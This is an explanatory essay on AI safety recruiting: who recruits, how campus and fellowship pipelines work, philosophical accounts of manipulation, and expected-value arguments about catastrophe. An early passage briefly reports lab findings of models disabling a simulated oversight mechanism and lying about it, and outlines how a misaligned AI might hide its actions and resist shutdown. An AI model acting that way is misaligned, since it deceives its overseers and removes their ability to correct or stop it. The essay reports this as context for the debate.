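# Whether the stakes of AI catastrophe justify high-intensity recruiting

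## How people are recruited to work on AI risk

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy that aims to prevent catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence. The field is small. Dewi Erwan, who runs the training organisation BlueDot Impact, estimated in October 2026 that two to three thousand people work in it full-time. Student groups, free courses, fellowships and career advisers recruited many of them. Most of the recruiters believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and that too few people are trying to prevent it. Some recruit gently and others pressure people, and there is disagreement about whether the size of the danger justifies the pressure.

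### The fear and the doubts

Concern about loss of control motivates most of this recruiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, uses the term for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The argument for taking this seriously is roughly that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a system "misaligned", with goals that conflict with what the developers intended. Hiding its actions and resisting shutdown would help a misaligned system that plans well, since it can't achieve its goals once someone switches it off. If such a system has enough ability and enough access to computers and people, nobody may be able to stop it.

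Doubters dispute different links in that chain. Some think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Laboratory evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Researchers have seen models disable a simulated oversight mechanism and then make false statements about it, but they had told the models to achieve a goal "at all costs", so the result is better evidence that models can do this than that they are inclined to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. Models have improved since then. When a scientific panel convened by the UN (2026) released its first findings in July, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic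 harm as capabilities grow.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority of very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2% (as quoted in Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates, including below 0.01% from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, 20% from Yoshua Bengio, and above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the problem. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, and they don't all refer to the same event, since some people mean extinction and others a permanent loss of power. Still, some of the field's most prominent scientists share the worry. Bengio and Geoffrey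 Hinton both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### Who recruits, and whom they want

University groups do much of the early recruiting. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. They also count groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. Their project searches LinkedIn, Discord and personal networks for students who might start groups at universities without one, then uses a short call to check each candidate's commitment to the mission, knowledge of the field, initiative and free time.

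Other organisations recruit people at other stages. BlueDot runs free online courses. SPAR pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for part-time, remote projects lasting three months. MATS, a full-time research fellowship with sites in Berkeley and London, is more intensive and takes far fewer people. The career adviser 80,000 Hours publishes guides, podcasts and videos, and draws up lists of promising candidates for employers. Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024, runs SPAR, supports student groups and holds short residential-style workshops for people close to a career change. Campaign groups need volunteers more than researchers. At a 2026 gathering of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, participants made signs, trained in lobbying, met representatives and protested, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*.

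Recruiters typically look for talented students, but they also consider people with other backgrounds. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative received 94 applications for its policy course in autumn 2025, 38 of them from non-students. Its organisers look for impressive achievements in a person's own field, reliability, and a willingness to change plans when the evidence changes. MATS welcomes researchers with no machine-learning experience and policy professionals from fields such as national security. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the worst shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists who can run projects and organisations.

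### From a first event to a salary

The Georgia Tech group's own account of its year shows how campus recruiting works. A student sees a poster, a stall or a speaker evening and applies for the introductory "fellowship", a discussion course with set readings. Organisers look for the students who seem most able and most interested, and focus on them. They meet these students one to one, recommend research projects, send them to workshops and tell them they would make good organisers. The group's leaders hold about four one-to-one meetings a week with newcomers because, in their words, "It takes frequent contact for someone to consider switching career paths." In one of the group's success stories, an organiser had dinner with a student and brought him into the organising team within about a week. He is now chief of staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

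Most people do not get far in the process. The group accepted roughly 170 of 359 applications over the academic year, and about half the participants in a typical technical course were still attending by the end, compared with 85% for policy. More than 15 members went on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs. The organisers observe that almost everyone who got that far had shown interest in AI safety early on, so it is hard to know how much the dinners and meetings influenced them and how much the organisers were good at spotting people already heading for such work.

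People usually take more steps between university and a job in the field. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, asks for people who have already taken a BlueDot or university course, or read widely, and want to move faster into a fellowship, job or project. The next step is a programme like SPAR or MATS. For summer 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200 for about twelve weeks, with free housing and food. BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave a job to enter the field. Although organisers actively recruit newcomers, the later fellowships reject most applicants.

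In March 2026, Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tested how much a single public event could change people's views of AI risk. Soares gave a short talk on why advanced AI threatens extinction, Kestin questioned him with counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience filled in the same anonymous survey before and after. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject shifted most. Nine of them raised their estimate, none lowered it, and their confidence in their answers rose more than any other group's. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

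The study was small, and its participants had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, given by one of the book's two authors. Nobody checked whether the participants' new beliefs lasted a month or whether anyone changed jobs. Still, the result would encourage recruiters and worry critics, because the people who knew least about the arguments changed their beliefs the most after about an hour.

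The later stages are getting faster too. When Kairos started, its staff thought the best people in its programmes would take one to three years to have an impact. They now estimate five to nine months, mainly because recruits feel more urgency. They also say many more people are making "highly risky lateral moves", such as dropping out of university or leaving a well-paid job to retrain.

### How the recruiting grew

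The oldest source of recruits is a subculture more than a programme. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it turned to the dangers of such a system in 2005. A community of "rationalists", who set out to reason better and valued inconvenient truths and quantitative argument, grew around Yudkowsky's writings and the shared blog LessWrong. In the 2010s the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley non-profit with close ties to MIRI, ran multi-day workshops on reasoning techniques, and some participants went on to work on AI risk.

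The next wave of recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, and the movement's early members asked questions such as which charities save the most lives per dollar. Many came to think that reducing the risk of human extinction did more good than anything else. EA student groups grew fast in 2021 and 2022, when Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, funded student organisers. A student might join to talk about global poverty and, some months later, be planning a career in AI safety. BlueDot began in the same period as reading groups at the University of Cambridge.

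Some funders had doubts about recruiting people through EA and its philosophy. Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded community growth among EAs concerned with the long-term future. In a July 2022 memo, later made public in *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel 2023), she argued for telling people about the danger directly. She thought the philosophy put off people who might have been useful, and that nobody needs a theory of the far future to care that they and their families might die. She was also concerned about honesty, because it felt "a bit dicey" to introduce people to EA when the recruiters wanted and expected them to end up somewhere more specific. Jelle Donders, replying to her, worried that a movement that led with extinction could become more dogmatic, because its members would spend less time comparing that cause with others.

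Recruiting practice moved in the direction Zabel favoured. From about 2023, as chatbots made AI progress visible to the public, separate AI safety groups multiplied on campuses, and the support for them became more separate from EA. Kairos took over a mentoring programme from the Centre for Effective Altruism. In July 2025 it also took over Open Philanthropy's funding for organisers of AI safety student groups (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). Even in separate AI safety groups, organisers did not always lead with the danger. One organiser in *AI Safety University Organizing* describes playing down catastrophic risk at first, so that it came to participants as "more of a gradual realization".

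Growth since 2025 has been much larger. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) describes how 80,000 Hours, an adviser that had covered many causes, narrowed its work to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours also sought a mass audience. The first long video on its new channel, about a scenario of very rapid AI progress called AI 2027, had 5.1 million views by the time of the organization's mid-2025 review. Kairos raised $50 million in 2026 for two years of work and grew from three staff in January to twelve. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million in total and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year, according to its *About us*. The figures for MATS come from its *Summer 2026* and its analysis of applicants, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

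| Programme | What it offers | Recent scale |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact courses | Free online introduction | Over 10,000 participants in total; the first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 |
| Pathfinder, run by Kairos | Money and mentors for student organisers | Over 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 |
| SPAR, run by Kairos | Part-time research with a mentor | 6,000 applications in one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier; over 500 places expected |
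| Kairos workshops | Short in-person events | Six planned for June to November 2026, about 30 people each |
| MATS | Full-time research fellowship | 2,210 applications and about 120 offers for summer 2026 |

These are the organisations' own numbers, and the easiest ones to collect (applications, people trained) are the least informative about careers. MATS and Kairos also report on the jobs people took afterwards. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and calls that count conservative. Neither figure shows how many would have gone into this work without the programmes. Kairos concedes that this is harder to establish, but believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of its 80, partly because many of them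 had been in no other organisation's programmes.

### Expected value, and the question it raises

Much of the case for moving into this field, and for persuading others to move, rests on expected value: multiply how good or bad each possible outcome is by its probability, then add up the results. Take two careers, with invented numbers. A doctor will certainly save 50 lives. An AI safety researcher has a one in 100 million chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, and otherwise saves nobody. Eight billion divided by 100 million is 80, so the researcher's career is worth 80 lives in expectation and beats the doctor's, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Now make the chance one in a billion. The researcher's figure drops to 8 and the doctor wins easily. The whole comparison hangs on a tiny probability that nobody knows how to measure. (Counting the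 future generations that extinction would rule out makes the totals enormously larger, and some EAs do count them.)

The same calculation can be done for recruiting. If one more researcher is worth 80 lives, the harm of irritating a student with a third phone call seems very small by comparison, and so does the harm of lying to them.

High-intensity recruiting uses urgency, repeated contact, immersive events or strong personal appeals to move people quickly into AI safety work. A recruiter can do all of that honestly. She can tell a student that she thinks there are five years left, explain why, admit that many experts disagree, and still ask him to give up his summer job. Manipulation, roughly defined, bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses instead of giving reasons. The same recruiter would be manipulating the student if she kept quiet about the experts who disagree, or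 if she waited until one in the morning on the last night of a retreat to ask for his decision because she knew he would be too tired to think. An argument that the stakes of an AI catastrophe justify high-intensity recruiting may therefore not justify manipulation.

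## What makes recruiting high-intensity, and when it becomes manipulation

Recruiting can be intense in several ways, and these can vary independently. A recruiter can contact a student often, tell him that time is short, or ask for a lot, such as a year of his degree. She can also recruit him somewhere that fills his days and keeps him away from the people he normally sees, or make it hard for him to say no. A student may find it much harder to refuse a friend who brings up the same reading group every Thursday than to walk away from a stranger at a stall who urges him to drop out, even though the stranger is asking for far more.

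Recruiters can do all of this without deceit. The Georgia Tech organisers could tell newcomers why they keep arranging meetings. A student who gets a message every Monday reading "I still think you should apply" may find it tiresome, but he knows what the sender wants. Urgency is honest when the recruiter really expects advanced AI within a few years, or when applications really close on Friday. A recruiter can ask a student to leave his degree and tell him in the same conversation that the research fellowships reject most applicants. Retreat organisers can publish the timetable and purpose before anyone books travel.

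Difficulty in saying no is harder to judge. A candidate may find it hard to refuse because he likes the recruiter, the stipend is large, or he can't find a flaw in her argument, and none of these makes the recruiting wrong. She may tell him that she'll be disappointed if he refuses, provided that's true. But she can make refusing hard on purpose without saying anything false, for instance by asking him in front of ten people who have already said yes. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be manipulation.

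### Persuasion, coercion and deception

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer in summer, so late shifts would earn the team more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can see what she is doing and can decide that working late isn't worth it. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, and they can't afford to lose the job, she coerces them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. If she makes the same threat without the authority to sack anybody, she deceives them. The paper counts this deception as manipulation too, because the staff know that she is influencing them but are wrong about how.

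A campus organiser can argue, point to a stipend, or deceive. She can rarely coerce anyone, because a student who turns her down usually loses nothing he can't do without, though that changes once an organisation pays someone's wages and rent. Guilt trips and repeated reminders are harder to classify because they don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

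The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) lists ten tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation, including nagging, guilt trips, exaggerating the advantages of a choice, and heightening someone's fear of the alternative. It is surprisingly hard to write a definition that covers these tactics and excludes innocent influence.

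Some philosophers, including Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo, hold roughly that a manipulator deliberately makes someone worse at responding to reasons. This seems closer to the truth than the common idea that manipulation bypasses reason, which they have dropped because it is either too narrow or too broad. Subliminal advertising would literally bypass reason if it worked, but hardly anything a recruiter does would, since a student being guilt-tripped is still thinking. If any non-rational influence counts as bypassing reason, the definition covers far too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a suit to an interview. Hanna and Renzo's view still leaves open whether the reasons that count are the ones a person actually has or the ones he thinks he has.

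Others treat manipulation as trickery, with lying as only the most obvious kind. In an influential 1996 version, Robert Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. A belief should be true and relevant, a desire should fit what the person thinks he has reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone away from those ideals, as Iago does when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello jealous. But people disagree about how much fear or anger a situation deserves, so Noggle used the influencer's own standards. On his 1996 view, a recruiter manipulates a student only if she pushes him towards a belief, desire or emotion that she herself considers false, irrelevant or inappropriate.

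Nagging and peer pressure can work without anyone believing anything false, so it isn't obvious that they count as trickery. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient has doubts and could refuse, but takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases between persuasion and coercion and call them manipulation. Most philosophers who write about pressure think it is only one form of manipulation. Persistence alone doesn't seem to be enough to make something manipulative. Someone who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop is overdoing it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that he isn't manipulating anyone.

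Susser and colleagues don't count any of the pressure cases as manipulation. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In one of their examples, friends parade martinis in front of a martini lover on a night when he shouldn't drink, and he gives in. In another, different friends hear that he plans a night of drinking, which he agrees is a bad idea. They quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, and he decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group manipulated him, even though the articles did him good. He could see what the first group was doing and argue with himself about whether to drink. They treat an open guilt trip the same way. If the target can resist it and doesn't, bad reasons have moved him, and if he can't resist it, it is coercion.

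This view excludes nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. Noggle (2021) objects in *Manipulation in Politics* that these seem manipulative, and often work, even when the target knows exactly what is going on. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he argues that trickery and pressure fall under one definition because both are attempts to get someone to make a mistake. A trick gives the person a faulty belief or feeling. Pressure exploits weakness of will, so the person says yes to make it stop even though he still thinks he should say no.

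Michael Klenk focuses instead on the influencer's attitude. He thinks she manipulates if she doesn't care whether her method shows the other person any reason to do what she wants. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work, because influence becomes gradually more manipulative as it gains more of several features, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Recruiters are unlikely to get an agreed definition soon. Noggle and Cohen each published a book on the subject in 2025, and the Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled a debate between them for September 2026.

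### Trying the definitions on recruiters

None of these philosophers was writing about AI safety, so the table's verdicts apply their definitions to cases they didn't consider. "Worse reasoning" is Hanna and Renzo's view, and "trickery" is Noggle's 1996 version, which uses the recruiter's own standards.

| Case | Worse reasoning | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank statement that the speaker expects catastrophe | No | No | No | No |
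| Memorised script, every line true | Depends how the recruiter chose the lines | No | No | Possibly, if it passes for spontaneous talk |
| Notes kept without asking, then used to time an appeal to a low moment | Yes | Only if she thinks the feeling is unwarranted | Sometimes | Yes |
| Retreat with no time to check claims | Yes, if the organiser wants that effect | Yes, if she thinks checking would improve their beliefs | Yes, if delaying a decision is awkward | Only if she conceals the purpose |
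| Invented deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional appeal the recruiter thinks is warranted | Depends whether the emotion fits the facts | No | Only if refusing has a cost | No |
| Strong belief hidden in order to seem moderate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a recruiter tells a student that she expects AI to kill nearly everyone within fifteen years, explains why, and adds that many experts think she is wrong. He may sleep badly for a week, but she hasn't manipulated him, because he knows what she believes and what she wants, and he can look for flaws in her reasoning. Distress is a poor sign of manipulation, since a manipulative conversation can leave someone feeling wonderful. The case changes if she describes the deaths again, in more detail, each time he hesitates, because she is then using his fear to persuade him without telling him anything new.

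Memorising a script does little to make recruiting manipulative. Teachers repeat lectures, and a nervous nineteen-year-old at a stall will probably explain AI risk more accurately with a script than without one. The content matters more. "I don't say this to many people, but you'd be exceptional at this" is a lie if the recruiter says it to everybody.

A recruiting script that contains no false sentences can still be questionable because of how it was written. Suppose organisers test twenty opening lines and keep the one that gets the most sign-ups. If they never ask whether that line gives anyone a good reason to sign up, Klenk would call them manipulative. Noggle, on his 1996 account, probably wouldn't, because they needn't think they are leading anyone astray. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in "reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers",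 which fits these organisers well. In *Bad omens in current community building*, Hawking (2022) accused some student groups of chasing numbers, and groups that do this have an obvious motive to write scripts this way.

**The notes.** Keeping notes on a student doesn't influence him, so it can't be manipulation yet, though he might reasonably object on grounds of privacy. It depends what the recruiter writes down and how she uses it. "Second year, physics, worried about the maths" lets her send him an easier reading. "Lonely since the break-up, responds to praise" lets her pick the week to invite him to dinner and tell him that he belongs. For Susser and colleagues that would be close to a textbook case: she hides the influence and aims it at a weakness, and she has tailored it to one person, which they think makes it more worrying. They reach a similar verdict on a leaked Facebook strategy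 document about identifying the moments when teenagers felt insecure. (Facebook said that the features weren't for targeting advertisements.)

Noggle's 1996 test is less decisive, because if the recruiter likes the student and thinks he belongs, she is producing a feeling she considers appropriate. Asking his permission to keep the note would remove much of the secrecy. It is also a fair test of whether the note is acceptable, because few recruiters would want to ask a student whether they may record that he is lonely and responds to praise.

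If sessions at a retreat run from breakfast to midnight, phones stay in a box, and the organisers ask for decisions on Sunday evening, people must decide without having looked anything up or spoken to anyone who disagrees, even though every talk may have been accurate. Noggle distinguishes psychological manipulation, which changes someone's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the circumstances. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man, so he climbs a water tower and the police bring him back. He has changed what the police believe. The admitting officer knows that it is a stunt but admits him anyway, because he has changed her situation. An overfilled retreat has something of both, since the shortage of time is real and it keeps people from forming better beliefs. Tiredness makes this worse. Michael Cholbi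 has suggested that wearing down people's resistance can leave them with intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

Philosophers also disagree about how deliberate manipulation has to be. Susser and colleagues require an intention to hide the influence, so by their account an organiser who overfilled the weekend out of enthusiasm hasn't manipulated anyone. Marcia Baron thinks recklessness is enough, meaning that the organiser wants people to do something and takes little care over how she gets them to do it. An organiser who isn't sure which description fits her can tell participants to go home and answer in a fortnight. If she hates that idea because fewer of them would say yes, she should ask why fewer would. Some would drop out through procrastination, so the lower number wouldn't prove manipulation, but others would drop out because they had time to think.

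An **invented deadline** is easy to classify as manipulation. A recruiter tells a student, "I need an answer by Friday or the place goes to someone else," when there is no one else. She gives him a false belief and uses it to pressure him, as in the case of the sales manager's empty threat. Her good cause doesn't make it something other than manipulation. Susser and colleagues accept that someone might be justified in manipulating a kidnapper, but they insist that it would still be manipulation.

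A deadline is harder to classify when it is real only because the recruiter set it. She could wait until June for an answer, but she sets a Friday deadline and intends to enforce it. The student believes nothing false. Susser and colleagues would presumably treat this as an open incentive, while someone who counts pressure as manipulation would want to know why she chose Friday.

Recruiters can also invent a deadline by misstating their timelines, the estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work. For example, a recruiter who privately expects this in fifteen years might tell students to expect it in five. This is much harder to catch than a false application deadline, which students can check with the admissions office.

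The definitions diverge most on the sincere emotional appeal. The recruiter asks the student to picture his six-year-old sister and says the girl may not live to finish school. The recruiter is close to tears because she believes it. On Noggle's 1996 view, she isn't manipulating him, because she is trying to make him feel what she thinks the situation calls for. Noggle accepted that this holds even when the influencer's view is "culpably false". His example was a racist who stirs up racial fear, sincerely believing it is appropriate.

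Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, thinks this gives the wrong answer and constructs worse cases. In one, a racist school principal speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group to make her fearful, which he thinks is how someone in her place should feel. In another, a man called Egon believes that other people's ideal state is whatever serves Egon. By the 1996 definition he never manipulates anyone, even if he lies to people and plays on their feelings all day in his own interest. Werner also points out that the definition is little help to an influencer who worries about manipulating people. A recruiter who applies it to herself learns only that she isn't manipulating anyone, so long as she means what she says.

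The obvious fix is an objective standard, which Hanna prefers, under which recruiting is manipulative if the fear it provokes really is inappropriate, whatever the recruiter thinks. This is hard to apply to AI risk, because how much fear is appropriate depends on how dangerous AI is, which prominent people in the field still dispute. Until that dispute is settled, nobody can use the standard to tell whether this recruiter is manipulating the student. Noggle's 1996 standard doesn't help the student much either, because it gives the most convinced recruiters the most licence. A person who thinks extinction is nearly certain can sincerely regard almost any amount of terror as fitting.

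Noggle's test still rules some things out. A recruiter who puts the risk at 10% but talks so that the student leaves thinking it is certain has failed by her own standards. So has a recruiter who leaves out expert disagreement that she thinks is relevant to his decision. Susser and colleagues would not call the tearful recruiter manipulative, because she is open about what she is doing, though they might add that the student acted for bad reasons. Anyone who cares about pressure will also want to know whether she punishes him for saying no, for example by no longer speaking to him.

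A reasonable compromise is for the recruiter to share her fear and also give the recruit a way to check whether it is warranted. She can tell him how frightened she is and how likely she thinks the catastrophe is, and then tell him what other experts estimate.

### Hiding a strong belief to seem moderate

A recruiter can also mislead by saying too little. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that AI kills everyone, and she tells a student that her group discusses "some interesting questions about technology policy". She contacts him once, mentions no deadline, asks for an hour a week and wouldn't mind if he said no. This is very mild recruiting, but she wants him to end up working on extinction risk, and she plans to tell him so once he has friends in the group because she guesses he would leave if she told him now. This is clearly hidden influence, and it is also trickery, because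 she wants him to have a false belief about what she thinks and what the group is for. Noggle's list of things people commonly call manipulation includes a similar case from politics, in which a candidate conceals that he will support a policy most voters oppose.

The organiser in *AI Safety University Organizing* who played down catastrophic risk at first did something like this. Recruiters can reply that nobody can explain AI risk in the thirty seconds a passing student allows, and that a student who hears about extinction first may stop listening before the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a similar defence of "nudges", small changes in how people see their options that steer them towards one of them. According to this defence, every presentation steers people somewhat, so choosing the direction isn't manipulative. The entry responds with the example of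 a man on a crowded subway train, on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Similarly, a recruiter has to leave most things out of a first conversation, but she doesn't have to choose what to leave out in order to mislead the student.

The difference between reticence and concealment usually becomes clear when the student asks a direct question. If he asks, "Do you actually think this could kill us?" and the recruiter answers, "Yes, I'd say fifty-fifty, though most researchers put it lower", then she was only being reticent earlier. If she answers that opinions vary, she is using a true statement to conceal her own view. She does the same if she quotes the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers and lets him assume that it is her own estimate. He may well be deciding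 how worried to be based on how worried she is, and either answer would mislead him about that.

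## The argument that the stakes justify it

A recruiter who defends pressure by pointing to the size of the danger relies on four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would be immensely bad, and it isn't very unlikely.
2. Recruiting more people into AI safety makes it less likely.
3. Intense methods add more useful work than they destroy.
4. No moral constraint outweighs the gain.

If all four premises are true, intense recruiting does more good than not recruiting, and nothing forbids it. But it still might not be better than gentle recruiting, which is the realistic alternative for most organisers. So the third premise has to mean that intense methods are better than open, patient ones. Philosophers have written a great deal about the first premise and much less about the third, even though the third depends most on what recruiters do.

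### How bad a catastrophe would be

Some people think extinction would be immensely bad mainly because of everyone who would never be born. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation might then continue for another billion years.

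Nick Bostrom estimates the stakes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there could be at least 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) future lives. Reducing the risk of losing that future by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation.

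Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, reach similar conclusions from a range of estimates. Strong longtermism is roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Their most cautious estimate of the number of people still to come is 10¹⁴, which makes Bostrom's tiny cut in risk worth a million lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which makes it worth ten quadrillion. The estimates differ so much because the largest scenarios dominate the average. For example, someone who expects 10 billion people a century for a million years must multiply her estimate by about 100 if she gives a 1% chance to a trillion people a century for 100 million years. Greaves and MacAskill apply the argument to a graduate called Adam, who can train as a development economist or an AI safety researcher, and conclude that the AI safety career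 seems better in expectation.

This argument assumes that it is good to bring happy people into existence. Many people reject that because they think nobody is worse off for never having been born, so extinction is bad only for the people it kills. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could also go wrong without ending civilisation. If badly designed AI systems came to control a large future population, those people would have existed whether or not this happened, but their lives would be worse because of it.

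A recruiter can also make the argument without counting future generations. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion then saves eight lives in expectation, as in the comparison with the doctor. Gregory Lewis (2018) counted the value this way in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* because disagreement about potential people is so common. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, AI safety researcher Neel Nanda (2022) argues that a 1% chance of AI causing extinction in his lifetime is enough to justify working on the risk. His own estimate was 10–20%, and he doesn't really consider himself a longtermist.

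Shulman and Thornley make the most careful case based on the interests of people now alive in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the next century carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, there is at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people or more. Spread evenly over the century, that gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

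AI contributes most to that total, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative. Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to catastrophe. The 50% looks low after recent progress. The 20% is still a judgment, as is the median answer of 5% from the AI researchers.

Shulman and Thornley also think the argument from future generations "overshoots". A government that followed it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. The argument overshoots for recruiters too. Suppose a recruiter wrecks a student's health and thereby cuts the risk by one in a trillion. By Bostrom's figure, she has saved 10,000 lives in expectation. If only living people count, she has saved less than a hundredth of one. So almost any reduction in risk can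 outweigh almost any harm to a student unless the recruiter counts only the living, in which case she has to consider how large the reduction is.

### Gambling on tiny probabilities

Although most published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe aren't tiny, any one recruit has only a tiny chance of preventing one. Some philosophers doubt that anyone should act on chances that small, whatever the payoff.

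Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die for nothing. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that you should accept gambles like this however small the probability gets, provided the payoff is large enough. To most people it seems at least permissible to save the thousand.

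Avoiding fanaticism is surprisingly difficult without accepting something else that looks wrong. Greaves and MacAskill cite an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which runs roughly as follows, with invented numbers. Someone who is certain to save 1,000 lives is offered a 99% chance of saving 10,000 instead, which seems a good trade. The next trade again multiplies the lives by ten and the probability by 0.99, and it seems good too. After 3,000 such trades, the chance of saving anybody is below one in ten trillion. Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to refuse one of the trades, and so has to hold that a very slight drop in probability can matter more than any increase in the number of lives. Beckstead and Thomas call this view "timid" and show that it leads to implausibly extreme risk aversion in some cases.

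Greaves and MacAskill's other reply is that the probabilities aren't very small for society as a whole. They suggest that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. They admit that this reply works less well for individuals. If $10 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000, a donor who gives $10,000 cuts it by one in 100 billion, and it is hard to think of ordinary decisions that depend on such a small chance. They still lean towards trusting expected value, but they list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case.

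A recruiter deciding whether to push one student is in a position much closer to the donor's than to society's. Leaving out future generations doesn't help her, because her chance of making the difference is the same whoever she counts. She could reply that she is choosing a policy, and that a thousand recruiters pushing harder would have a much better chance of making a difference. That seems fair, but she then also has to count the damage a thousand pushy recruiters would do.

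### When a 1% chance is supposed to be enough

The very large estimates of the future's value also depend on how much risk remains after the present danger passes. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in this century and in every century after it. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that average to five, adding one century, or about 10 billion lives. That is a huge amount of good, but if 10¹⁶ lives would follow once this century's danger passed, eliminating the 20% risk would save two quadrillion lives in expectation.

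Numbers like that depend on some version of the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. He has several other objections of this kind, which David Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, summarises as implying that the expected number of future people is much lower than longtermists estimate.

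*Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Richard Yetter Chappell, 2025) replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. Even if we should be 99% confident in a model with low stakes, a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, unless some opposite possibility cancels it out. A critic would have to show that the high-stakes scenario is vanishingly unlikely.

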